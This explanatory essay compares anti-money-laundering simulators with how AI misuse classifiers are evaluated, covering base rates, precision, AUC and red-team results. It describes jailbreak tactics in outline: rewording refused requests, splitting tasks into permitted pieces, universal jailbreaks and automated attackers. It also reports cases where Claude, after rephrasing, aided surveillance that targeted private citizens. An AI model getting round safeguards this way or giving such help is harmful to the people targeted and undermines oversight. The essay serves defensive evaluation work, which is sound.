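# Testing AI misuse classifiers when confirmed cases are rare: what anti-money laundering simulators offer

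## Two monitoring problems with few confirmed cases

Money laundering is the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. Banks have a legal duty to look for it among their customers' payments, and the rules and systems they use are called anti-money laundering, or AML. More recently, companies that offer AI systems to the public have begun screening what people ask those systems to do, because a small number of users want help with a cyberattack, a weapon or a large fraud. Both banks and AI companies have to find a few offenders among a large amount of lawful activity, and they seldom learn for certain which offenders they caught and which they missed.

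Without that knowledge, it is hard to say how good a monitor is. AML researchers have tried to get around this problem with simulators, programs that generate payments for an invented population, including hidden launderers whose identities the tester knows. AI companies might be able to test their monitors the same way, but this hypothesis still needs testing, and it depends on how closely the details of the two problems match. It covers monitoring the people who use an AI system, not monitoring the system itself for misconduct, which raises other questions.

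### From a payment to a courtroom

Laundering usually goes through three stages. In placement, launderers bring the criminal money into the financial system, for instance as cash deposits. In layering, they move it through a series of accounts or companies to make it hard to trace. In integration, they spend or invest it as if it were honest income. In real cases, the stages can overlap. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the example of couriers who pay drug money into their own accounts in small amounts and send it on to a shell company as payment for services, which is placement and layering at once.

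Nobody knows how much money criminals launder. According to the *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026), criminals in the United States take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year from fraud and the drug trade, and launderers try to hide such money among trillions of dollars of lawful transactions. Estimates for a single country can differ by a factor of three. Britain's National Crime Agency, in *NCA and FCA publish priorities to combat biggest economic crime threats*, estimated that criminals launder over £100 billion a year through or within the UK. *£325bn of 'dirty money' moves through UK annually, study finds* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes research that also counted corruption, illegal trade and tax evasion and reached a total of £325 billion. Any estimate of the share of laundering that banks catch is therefore uncertain too. *AMLGENTEX*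 (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate as low as 0.2%, which is best taken as an order of magnitude.

A bank might come to suspect a customer who deposits $3,000 in cash ten times in fifteen days. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and no single deposit comes near that, but a filter that adds up cash over fifteen days will raise an alert when the total reaches $30,000. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives almost exactly this example. (The FFIEC is the US bank supervisors' joint council, and the BSA, or Bank Secrecy Act, is the main American AML law.) Checking transactions for suspicious patterns is called transaction monitoring, and large banks typically automate it. Some add models that compare an account with its own past or with similar customers.

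An investigator then opens the alert, reads what the bank knows about the customer, searches public sources and writes down a conclusion. If the customer runs a market stall, regular cash is expected, and the investigator closes the alert. If the customer is a salaried clerk with no explanation for the money, the file goes to a person or committee that decides whether the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank must not tell the customer about the report. It normally has 30 days to file, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious, which can be some time after the alert.

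A bank needs only a reason to suspect a crime to file a SAR. It does not have to establish which crime produced the money, or that any crime occurred. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for making it.

The bank sees little of what happens next. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects SARs, publishes yearly figures, and its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs for that year. Police and tax investigators search FinCEN's database constantly, but more to build cases than to find them. In 88.6% of the investigations that IRS Criminal Investigation opened that year, the main subject already appeared in a bank filing, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with one. The FBI counted 2,795 convictions of people linked to bank filings, but the convictions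 were for all sorts of crime, and the filings include routine reports of large cash transactions.

Convictions for laundering itself are rarer still. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Money Laundering* reports that 1,170 of the 66,662 federal cases in fiscal 2025 involved laundering, or about one for every 4,100 SARs. This ratio doesn't measure how many SARs were right, because several reports may concern one person, many concern other crimes such as fraud, a prosecution can take years, and state cases aren't counted. But it does show how rarely a SAR could lead to a confirmed positive, meaning a case that investigation has established as real. Östman and colleagues, most of whom work at Swedish banks, write that banks rarely hear of a conviction promptly, if at all, and that by then criminals may have moved on to other methods.

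### From a request to a ban

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. Separately, the provider may run a misuse classifier, a model that scores the prompt, the answer or both for prohibited and dangerous use. If the score passes a threshold, the provider withholds the answer. The scoring and withholding happen during the conversation, before any human reviews it, whereas a bank's investigators usually examine a payment after the money has moved.

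One blocked answer proves little about the person who asked, who may be a student or a novelist. Providers therefore also use account-level monitors, which assess a user's history over time, and human investigators examine the cases that look serious. *Threat Intelligence* describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, handles these investigations. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and, in some cases, informs governments or the public.

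Bans are far more common than confirmed cases of dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on where Claude is available, so it is not a count of dangerous users. In a study of malicious cyber activity, Anthropic examined 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, selected from a larger number because there was enough detail about them for a thorough assessment.

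The few cases that reach the public are unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. The company says it chose the most notable and novel activity and that the cases "aren't typical misuse". They still show where safeguards can fail between a request and a ban. One case concerned three accounts that Anthropic linked to local security bodies in China. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on people whom the authorities wanted to keep quiet, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another of the linked operations, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic eventually banned the whole cluster.

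The AI company assigns the final label itself, and no court has to agree before it closes an account. Anthropic states its confidence in some of its attributions, and for one surveillance operation that confidence is only "medium". However, the provider's investigators can often read what the user asked for, while a bank sees amounts, dates and counterparties and must guess at the purpose. An AI provider may therefore find it easier than a bank to recognise an offence once it looks at the right account, but finding that account is a separate problem.

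### The basic measures

The same few measures describe both kinds of monitor. Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to real offenders, with the following results.

| | Offenders | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all accounts that belong to offenders, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of offenders that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to offenders, 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. The false alert share is the share of flagged accounts that are innocent, or about 93%.

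Reviewers also have limited time. If they can examine only 500 accounts in the period, their alert budget is 500, and the operator has to raise the threshold until the monitor flags no more than that. At the higher threshold, the monitor will usually stop flagging some of the 80 offenders as well as innocent users.

Bankers often use the term "false positive rate" for the false alert share. Östman and colleagues repeat published figures of 90–98% for the "false positive rate" of rule-based bank systems. These figures are believable as false alert shares, and the imaginary monitor above falls within the range even though it flags only one innocent account in a hundred. Taken literally, they would mean that the systems flag nearly every honest customer.

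In practice an operator can fill in only the top row of such a table, and only imperfectly. Nobody investigates the 98,921 accounts that raised no alert, so the 20 missed offenders stay unknown. The operator therefore can't calculate recall or prevalence, but can still estimate precision from the alerts that reviewers have examined. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, give this as a main reason for using invented data, because the simulator's author knows every laundering payment, while much of the laundering in real records goes undetected.

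### Seven difficulties, and whether AI providers share them

Swedish banks built the AMLGentex simulator with the research centre AI Sweden. For that project, Östman and colleagues listed seven difficulties based on the assessments of AML practitioners, so the list is expert opinion about banking. The comparison with AI providers below is an inference from what Anthropic has published about its own cases, and other providers may see things differently.

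1. Accounts form a network, so a transfer that looks ordinary by itself may be one leg of a scheme. AI providers face this too, but their users do not pay one another, and investigators have to infer the links from traces such as shared infrastructure. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it ascribed to two connected units working for Iranian security bodies.
2. Laundering is extremely rare among lawful payments. Dangerous misuse is presumably rare among ordinary requests as well, though the ban totals do not show how rare.
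3. Privacy rules limit what banks can tell each other. US law does let registered institutions share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 have signed up, yet by FinCEN's count only about 65,500 of the year's 4.8 million SARs mentioned such sharing. AI providers face a similar limit: Anthropic passes intelligence to partners in some cases, but it has no general view of what its users do with another company's model.
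4. Labels are scarce and unreliable, since a SAR records a suspicion. AI providers have the same trouble with bans.
5. Payment habits drift over time. AI use drifts too, and probably faster, because the models themselves keep changing. A way of running largely autonomous attacks that Anthropic had described in November 2025 for one suspected state group had spread, by September 2026, to every class of attacker it investigated.
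6. Criminals change their methods to avoid detection. So do people who misuse AI, as the rephrased request for the report shows.
7. Launderers imitate normal customers and deal mostly or partly with honest ones, which misleads detection methods that judge an account by its neighbours. AI providers certainly meet the imitation. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the surveillance software, where each piece of programming could pass for ordinary work. The part about neighbours carries over less well, for want of a payment network.

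So AI providers face some version of all seven, which justifies looking further but not much more. "Adaptation" can mean different things in the two settings. A launderer whose bank has filed a SAR is not supposed to find out, and may notice nothing until the bank closes the account or the police call. A chatbot user whose request is refused knows at once and can try another wording seconds later. A simulator in which offenders learn slowly, or only when they lose an account, might therefore be a fair test of a bank's monitor but overstate how well an AI provider's would work.

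The networks differ in a similar way. Altman and colleagues can trace illicit funds from the crime through every later transfer, because money leaves one account and arrives in another. When a person splits a dangerous project among several AI accounts, no such transfers connect the requests. The requests are linked by what their answers provide when combined. A simulator of AI misuse would have to represent that link before anyone could use the simulator to test whether a monitor can find it.

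## How AI misuse classifiers are tested now

AI developers test misuse classifiers mainly in four ways. They run the classifier on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless, pay people to try to get past it (red teaming), increasingly use another AI model to attack it, and count how often it blocks real users. All four tests produce numbers that resemble recall or a false positive rate, but the numbers describe different groups of prompts and people, so they must be interpreted with care when judging how well the classifier catches dangerous users.

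Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the company's system. Its developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model then generates requests and answers for the items on the list, and the developers create more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these. They train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Because the training data is synthetic, Anthropic could build the system without data from confirmed offenders, but testing it without such data is harder.

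### Prompts with known labels

Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, to test a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The jailbreaks used disguises that were not in the classifiers' training data, and the researchers discarded any that did not get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The model blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

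This measures recall, and the developers can repeat it on the next version. But all 5,681 prompts are disguised versions of the same ten questions, so the test covers many phrasings but very little of what an offender might ask about. Some published figures are even narrower, such as recall against a single known technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier for Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases".

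Independent tests of misuse classifiers are scarce. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) knew of only one earlier public benchmark. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts in three grades (benign, borderline and harmful) and more than 5,000 disguised versions. GPT-4 first sorted the prompts, and two AI safety experts then had to agree on every prompt in the borderline and harmful grades. Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised classifiers on the set, along with six general-purpose language models that they asked whether each prompt was harmful.

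The general models did better than the filters. The table below shows two general models and four filters. The paper's main results table seems to have its two detection headings reversed, because the breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard missing nearly every direct request. The table below switches them back.

| System | Jailbreaks detected | Direct harmful prompts detected | False positive rate | Overall score (best is 1) |
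|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than dangerous questions. NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, is itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability. They borrow the phrase "bitter lesson" from the observation that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat hand-built ones. All these systems are old by now, so their ranking matters less than how much the same filter's recall can change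 with the wording of the harmful prompts.

Detection rates also vary by subject. All six general models flagged every direct prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but none flagged more than 30% of the prompts in the "expert advice" category, perhaps because their standard of harm there differed from the labellers'. The percentages suggest that each category has only about 30 prompts. With so few, a detector with a true detection rate of 90% would still flag all 30 about 4% of the time. BELLS also tests only single prompts, not answers or longer conversations, and it leaves out the large AI companies' in-house monitors because outsiders had no access to them.

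Those companies publish some results themselves in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for general release, and Mythos 5.1, the same model for vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November. In the September card, Anthropic reports recall on harmful cyber requests and writes that the Fable 5.1 classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation". The accompanying text does not give the number of examples, so it is hard to say how much a perfect or near-perfect score means. Once a classifier passes a test completely, the test also can't show whether the next classifier is better.

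For another test in the card, Anthropic had a language model grade real traffic in which users were looking for software vulnerabilities. Because real users wrote these requests, the test is closer to deployment than any invented set. However, Anthropic drew the sample from traffic that its own monitoring probes had flagged. The test would therefore exclude any kind of request that the probes miss, and the classifier's score would not fall if it missed those requests too.

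The same card also reports results on a larger set of labelled prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran this test with the production safeguards switched off, so the results measure the model's own behaviour rather than the monitor's performance. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones.

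### People paid to break the classifier

People can change their approach when a classifier blocks them, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a bounty programme. They gave participants ten questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all of the questions in a field. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with what an unguarded model would produce. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded level of detail, though nine got past six questions.

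The prototype in this trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for it to be deployed. A later version refused about 1.74% for the same field. It also did better on a sample of the recorded attacks, but the red teamers had never tried to break this version.

The trial exposed faults that a labelled set would probably have missed. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The grading was also weak. Sharma and colleagues judged that participants had mostly exploited the grader, with answers that scored well but were not very useful, rather than defeating the classifiers.

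The participants' queries were also less harmful than one might expect. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of them to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced an answer that the grader counted as a success, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were in place. They suspect that participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the meaning changed. Red-team queries are therefore not confirmed positives, and a developer who computed recall by counting blocked queries would be mixing real attacks with queries that would have failed even without safeguards.

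Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a rate instead. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and counted how many such attacks turned up per thousand red-team queries. They compared four systems:

- The last-generation system checks the prompt and the answer separately, as in the 2025 paper.
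- The exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it.
- The two-stage cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends about a tenth of the traffic to a better one.
- The production-grade system puts a probe in front, a small detector that works from the guarded model's internal activity, and combines its score with a classifier's for anything suspicious.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusal rate on real traffic |
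|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clearly large. The robustness ranking is based on only 21 vulnerabilities, just one of them in the top-ranked system. If the production-grade system were no stronger than the last-generation one, which had 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, testers would expect to find about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they are not, since one person may send thousands of variations on one idea, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

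Conditions also changed between trials. Before testing the cascade, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Cunningham and colleagues found that the samples improved the submissions, so the later systems may have faced better attackers. The four systems also did not all guard the same model. The count of queries includes only participants whom the classifier blocked more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who used the free access for other things, but it would also exclude a tester skilled enough to rarely trigger the classifier.

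No attack on the cascade in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme finds such a jailbreak therefore depends on who takes part and how hard they try.

A vulnerability rate is better read as a rough measure of how much work it takes to find a way past the classifier. Even a precise rate would not measure recall. A rate of 0.005 per thousand does not mean that the classifier misses five harmful requests in a million, because most red-team queries are unsuccessful steps towards an attack, and an attack that works can be reused for as many questions as it works on. The amount of work required affects how many offenders will get through, but estimating the share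 caught would also require knowing how skilled and patient offenders are.

Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate real harm from red-team scores. They imagined a weapon project of 50 steps and assumed that an attacker as good as their best participant would get full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. They also assumed a 95% chance of completing a step with full detail and a 50% chance with half. Under these assumptions, the classifiers cut the chance of finishing the project by a factor of around 100,000. They rightly call this an illustration, because the factor is so large only as a result of multiplying 50 independent chances, and a real person whose experiment fails can ask again.

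Outside firms provide a further check. For the September system card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Its testers did not get a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review found that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, and in four of these sessions they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Because the policy allows each request, a test that scores single exchanges would record no misses by the monitor in those four sessions, while a test that scores the user's whole project might record four.

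### Attacks by another AI model

Human red teaming is slow, and a developer can't expect the same people to behave the same way when they test the next version. Tests with an automated attacker are easier to repeat. Anthropic uses one called rewind-attacker, a language model without safety training that plays the role of a human red teamer. It gets 400 calls to the guarded model, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The task is a concrete offensive goal in an isolated computer environment, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it, so the attacker gets no credit for impressive but useless text.

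For the September card, Anthropic removed two broken tasks, added seven, and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. Scores from before and after such changes aren't comparable, so it reran four models eight times each. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

The security firm Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. As with human testers, a failure to break through may reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong defence, and it is hard to know how either program compares with a determined criminal.

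Among current tests, the automated attacker most closely resembles the hidden offender in an AML simulator. It has a goal, its identity is known, and it changes its behaviour after being blocked. But the test includes no innocent users, so it can't measure precision or the share of alerts that are false. The published description of rewind-attacker also includes no penalty for repeated blocks. A real user who triggers a classifier hundreds of times might lose the account, and an account-level monitor would have a long record to examine. This kind of test may therefore be easier for the attacker than deployment would be, while leaving out offenders who avoid attention by making fewer requests.

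### Innocent users, and who counts as one

Any evaluation also needs to measure how the classifier affects people with no bad intentions. Sharma and colleagues measured this for the chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless material.

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark | 1.50% |
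| 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused itself |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% |

The same classifiers' false positive rate is almost 70 times higher on the hardest questions than in ordinary conversations. A rate calculated over all users mostly reflects people who never mention chemistry, and a research chemist would be wrongly flagged far more often. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at equal robustness, and they attribute the problem to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry.

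Developers also partly choose the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, for instance at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations, and then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A false positive rate therefore means little without the recall at the same threshold.

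A developer testing on live traffic usually has no labels, so it reports a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. In December 2025 Anthropic ran its production-grade system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting what users see. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of queries. If misuse is rare, the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than that, even if every flag were wrong. The flag rate is therefore a useful upper limit on false positives, but it doesn't measure recall, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have the lowest possible rate, 0%.

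Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2025 figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries. The table in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is a fairer guide. They say its refusal rates come from the first week after each system went live. In that table, the last-generation design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems had lower rates than the final one.

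Anthropic's handling of biology shows how much the definition of a classifier error depends on policy. The company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a question was blocked, the user got a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. It describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. Blocks in this margin count as false positives, but blocks on dual-use professional work, such as virology or drug development, do not, because the classifier is meant to catch such work.

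Flagging a vaccine researcher with honest aims can therefore count as a correct detection in Anthropic's terms, much as if a bank counted every large cash deposit as laundering. The label describes the content of the request, whereas a confirmed positive in AML describes what a person did. Labeling by content is defensible for a classifier that blocks answers, because it has no information about who is asking, and some knowledge may reasonably be considered too dangerous to give anonymous users. But if a monitor that ranks accounts for investigators used the same labels, biologists with honest aims would fill the top of its list.

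Outsiders also cannot tell whether the August change reduced recall. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no figure.

### Recall among real offenders

The two Anthropic papers, the September system card and the August update do not give the share of real offenders that the classifiers catch in deployment. BELLS could not measure it either, because it had no access to deployed monitors. The reason is much the same as in banking. The labelled prompts have known answers, but researchers wrote them. The red teamers are real people, but they are seeking a bounty and have the company's permission. Live traffic includes any real offenders, but nobody knows who they are unless something has already drawn attention to them.

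The published scores also count prompts, exchanges or successful attacks, and none gives the share of offending accounts that a monitor finds. That share cannot be calculated from recall per exchange alone. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful exchanges and each offender has five of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five escape is 0.2 to the fifth power, about 0.03%, so nearly every offender is flagged at least once. But if one offender in five has a jailbreak that always works and the others have none, recall per exchange is still 80%, yet a fifth of the offenders are never flagged, and they may well be the most capable. The red-team results emphasize universal jailbreaks, which suggests that the second case should be taken seriously.

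The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has tried to make such evaluations more systematic. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer making such an argument about misuse has to infer how well safeguards work against offenders from how well they work against testers, and that inference currently rests largely on judgement.

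Developers could get some evidence from offenders they learn about by other routes, such as the outside leads that Anthropic's investigators follow up. They could check what percentage of these offenders' accounts the classifiers had already flagged. This would give an estimate of recall among real offenders, but a skewed one, because people whom outsiders notice may be more careless than those nobody notices. Reviewing a random sample of the traffic that the classifiers let through would be less skewed, but offenders are presumably so rare that reviewers might read an enormous number of innocent conversations before finding a single miss.

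## What a score means when positives are rare

Offenders usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of real traffic. This makes precision higher on the test set, even if the classifier works equally well on both.

### From recall to precision

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N accounts, πN belong to offenders, and the monitor flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are innocent, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

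precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose an AI provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to offenders, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 90 offenders and about 1,000 innocent users, so its precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. On a balanced test set, where half the accounts belong to offenders, the same monitor has a precision of 99.9%.

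| Offenders per million accounts | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (balanced) | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

An alert multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an offender by r/f, which is 900 here. On the balanced set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 900:1. With 100 offenders in a million accounts, they rise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:11, so most alerts are still false.

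At this prevalence, the false positive rate affects precision much more than recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to 47%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar numbers and recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences, since the true one is rarely known. It also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, where attacks are a larger share of the cases. An AI provider could similarly run its account-level monitor only on users who have asked about dangerous subjects, but it would then miss any offender that first filter missed.

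*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. It was 100% on a pool where every item was positive, 91% where 82% were positive, and 18.3% where 10.5% were positive. Given the detector's false positive rate of 36%, the formula predicts 17.7% for the third pool, so the detector hadn't deteriorated. It had always been poor, but the other two pools had too few negatives for false positives to lower its precision much.

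Tests of AI monitors often have this problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for AI agents that follow instructions outsiders plant in the material they read. This threat differs from misuse by users, but the arithmetic is the same. Across the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases. No evaluation varied that share. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, one of their own detectors had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

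The formula also assumes that r and f stay the same when the population changes. Abbasi and colleagues found that the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble attacks. For the million-account provider, suppose 10,000 of the innocent users are chemists or security researchers and the monitor flags 5% of them. They add about 500 false alerts, and precision falls from 8% to under 6%.

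Simulator builders can work around the rarity of offenders by generating many of them to measure recall and many innocent users to measure the false positive rate, then applying the formula at several prevalences. This is less reliable for a payment network, because extra launderers would also change the network around honest accounts and perhaps those accounts' scores.

### Why AUC can hide poor alerts

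Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive above a random negative. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it doesn't show how many of the highest-scoring users are innocent when offenders are rare.

Suppose that 1% of the innocent users in the million-account population score higher than every offender, and the other 99% score lower than every offender. The AUC is 0.99, but a reviewer working down the list would go through 9,999 innocent accounts before reaching the first offender. Average precision (AP), which averages precision over the levels of recall, is about 0.005. Another monitor might put 80 of the 100 offenders at the very top and rank the other 20 no better than chance. Its AUC would be lower, at about 0.90, but its AP would be about 0.80, and it would be far more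 useful to the reviewer.

In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on four synthetic laundering datasets and found a similar pattern. They built one of the datasets, also called TransXion, with launderers designed to be hard to detect. The table gives the results for Multi-GIN, a graph neural network that judges each payment partly by the payments around it.

| Dataset | AUC | AP |
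|---|---|---|
| SAML-D | 0.99998 | 0.992 |
| AMLWorld | 0.986 | 0.638 |
| TransXion | 0.969 | 0.288 |
| AMLSim | 0.930 | 0.693 |

Multi-GIN has a higher AUC on TransXion than on AMLSim, but its AP on TransXion is less than half its AP on AMLSim. Chen and colleagues explain that AUC counts every pair of a laundering payment and a lawful one, including the easy pairs, while AP depends mainly on the highest scores. The highest scores lead to alerts, and on TransXion many of them belong to lawful payments.

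AUC can also make a classifier look worse than it is. LightGBM, a decision-tree model that scores each payment separately, had an AUC of 0.41 on TransXion, which is worse than guessing. But its AP of 0.031 was about 20 times what chance would give, because a random ranking has an AP equal to the prevalence (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022), and only 4,641 of TransXion's 3,029,170 payments, or 0.15%, are laundering. Its highest scores therefore contained some information.

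AP depends on prevalence, so differences in AP between datasets can partly reflect how common laundering is in each. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this by recalculating each precision at one chosen prevalence before averaging, and the same could be done for the laundering datasets. This adjustment would probably not change the main conclusion about SAML-D. A near-perfect score on both measures suggests that its laundering is too easy to recognise for the dataset to separate good detectors from very good ones.

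*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common view that AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, essentially AP) is always a better measure than AUROC when positives are rare. AP gives more weight to the highest-scoring cases, and whether this is desirable depends on how the scores are used. It seems right for a monitor that passes its highest scores to a few reviewers, but *Resolving power* (2023) points out that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare.

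### What banks call the false positive rate

Several AML papers support reading the 90–98% "false positive rate" of banks' rule-based systems as the share of alerts that are false. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of one bank, states that over 90% of all alerts across the industry are false. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) puts the figure at up to 98% or more of alarms. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives "false positives rates" of 95–98%, but it counts true and false positives only among alerts that investigators review.

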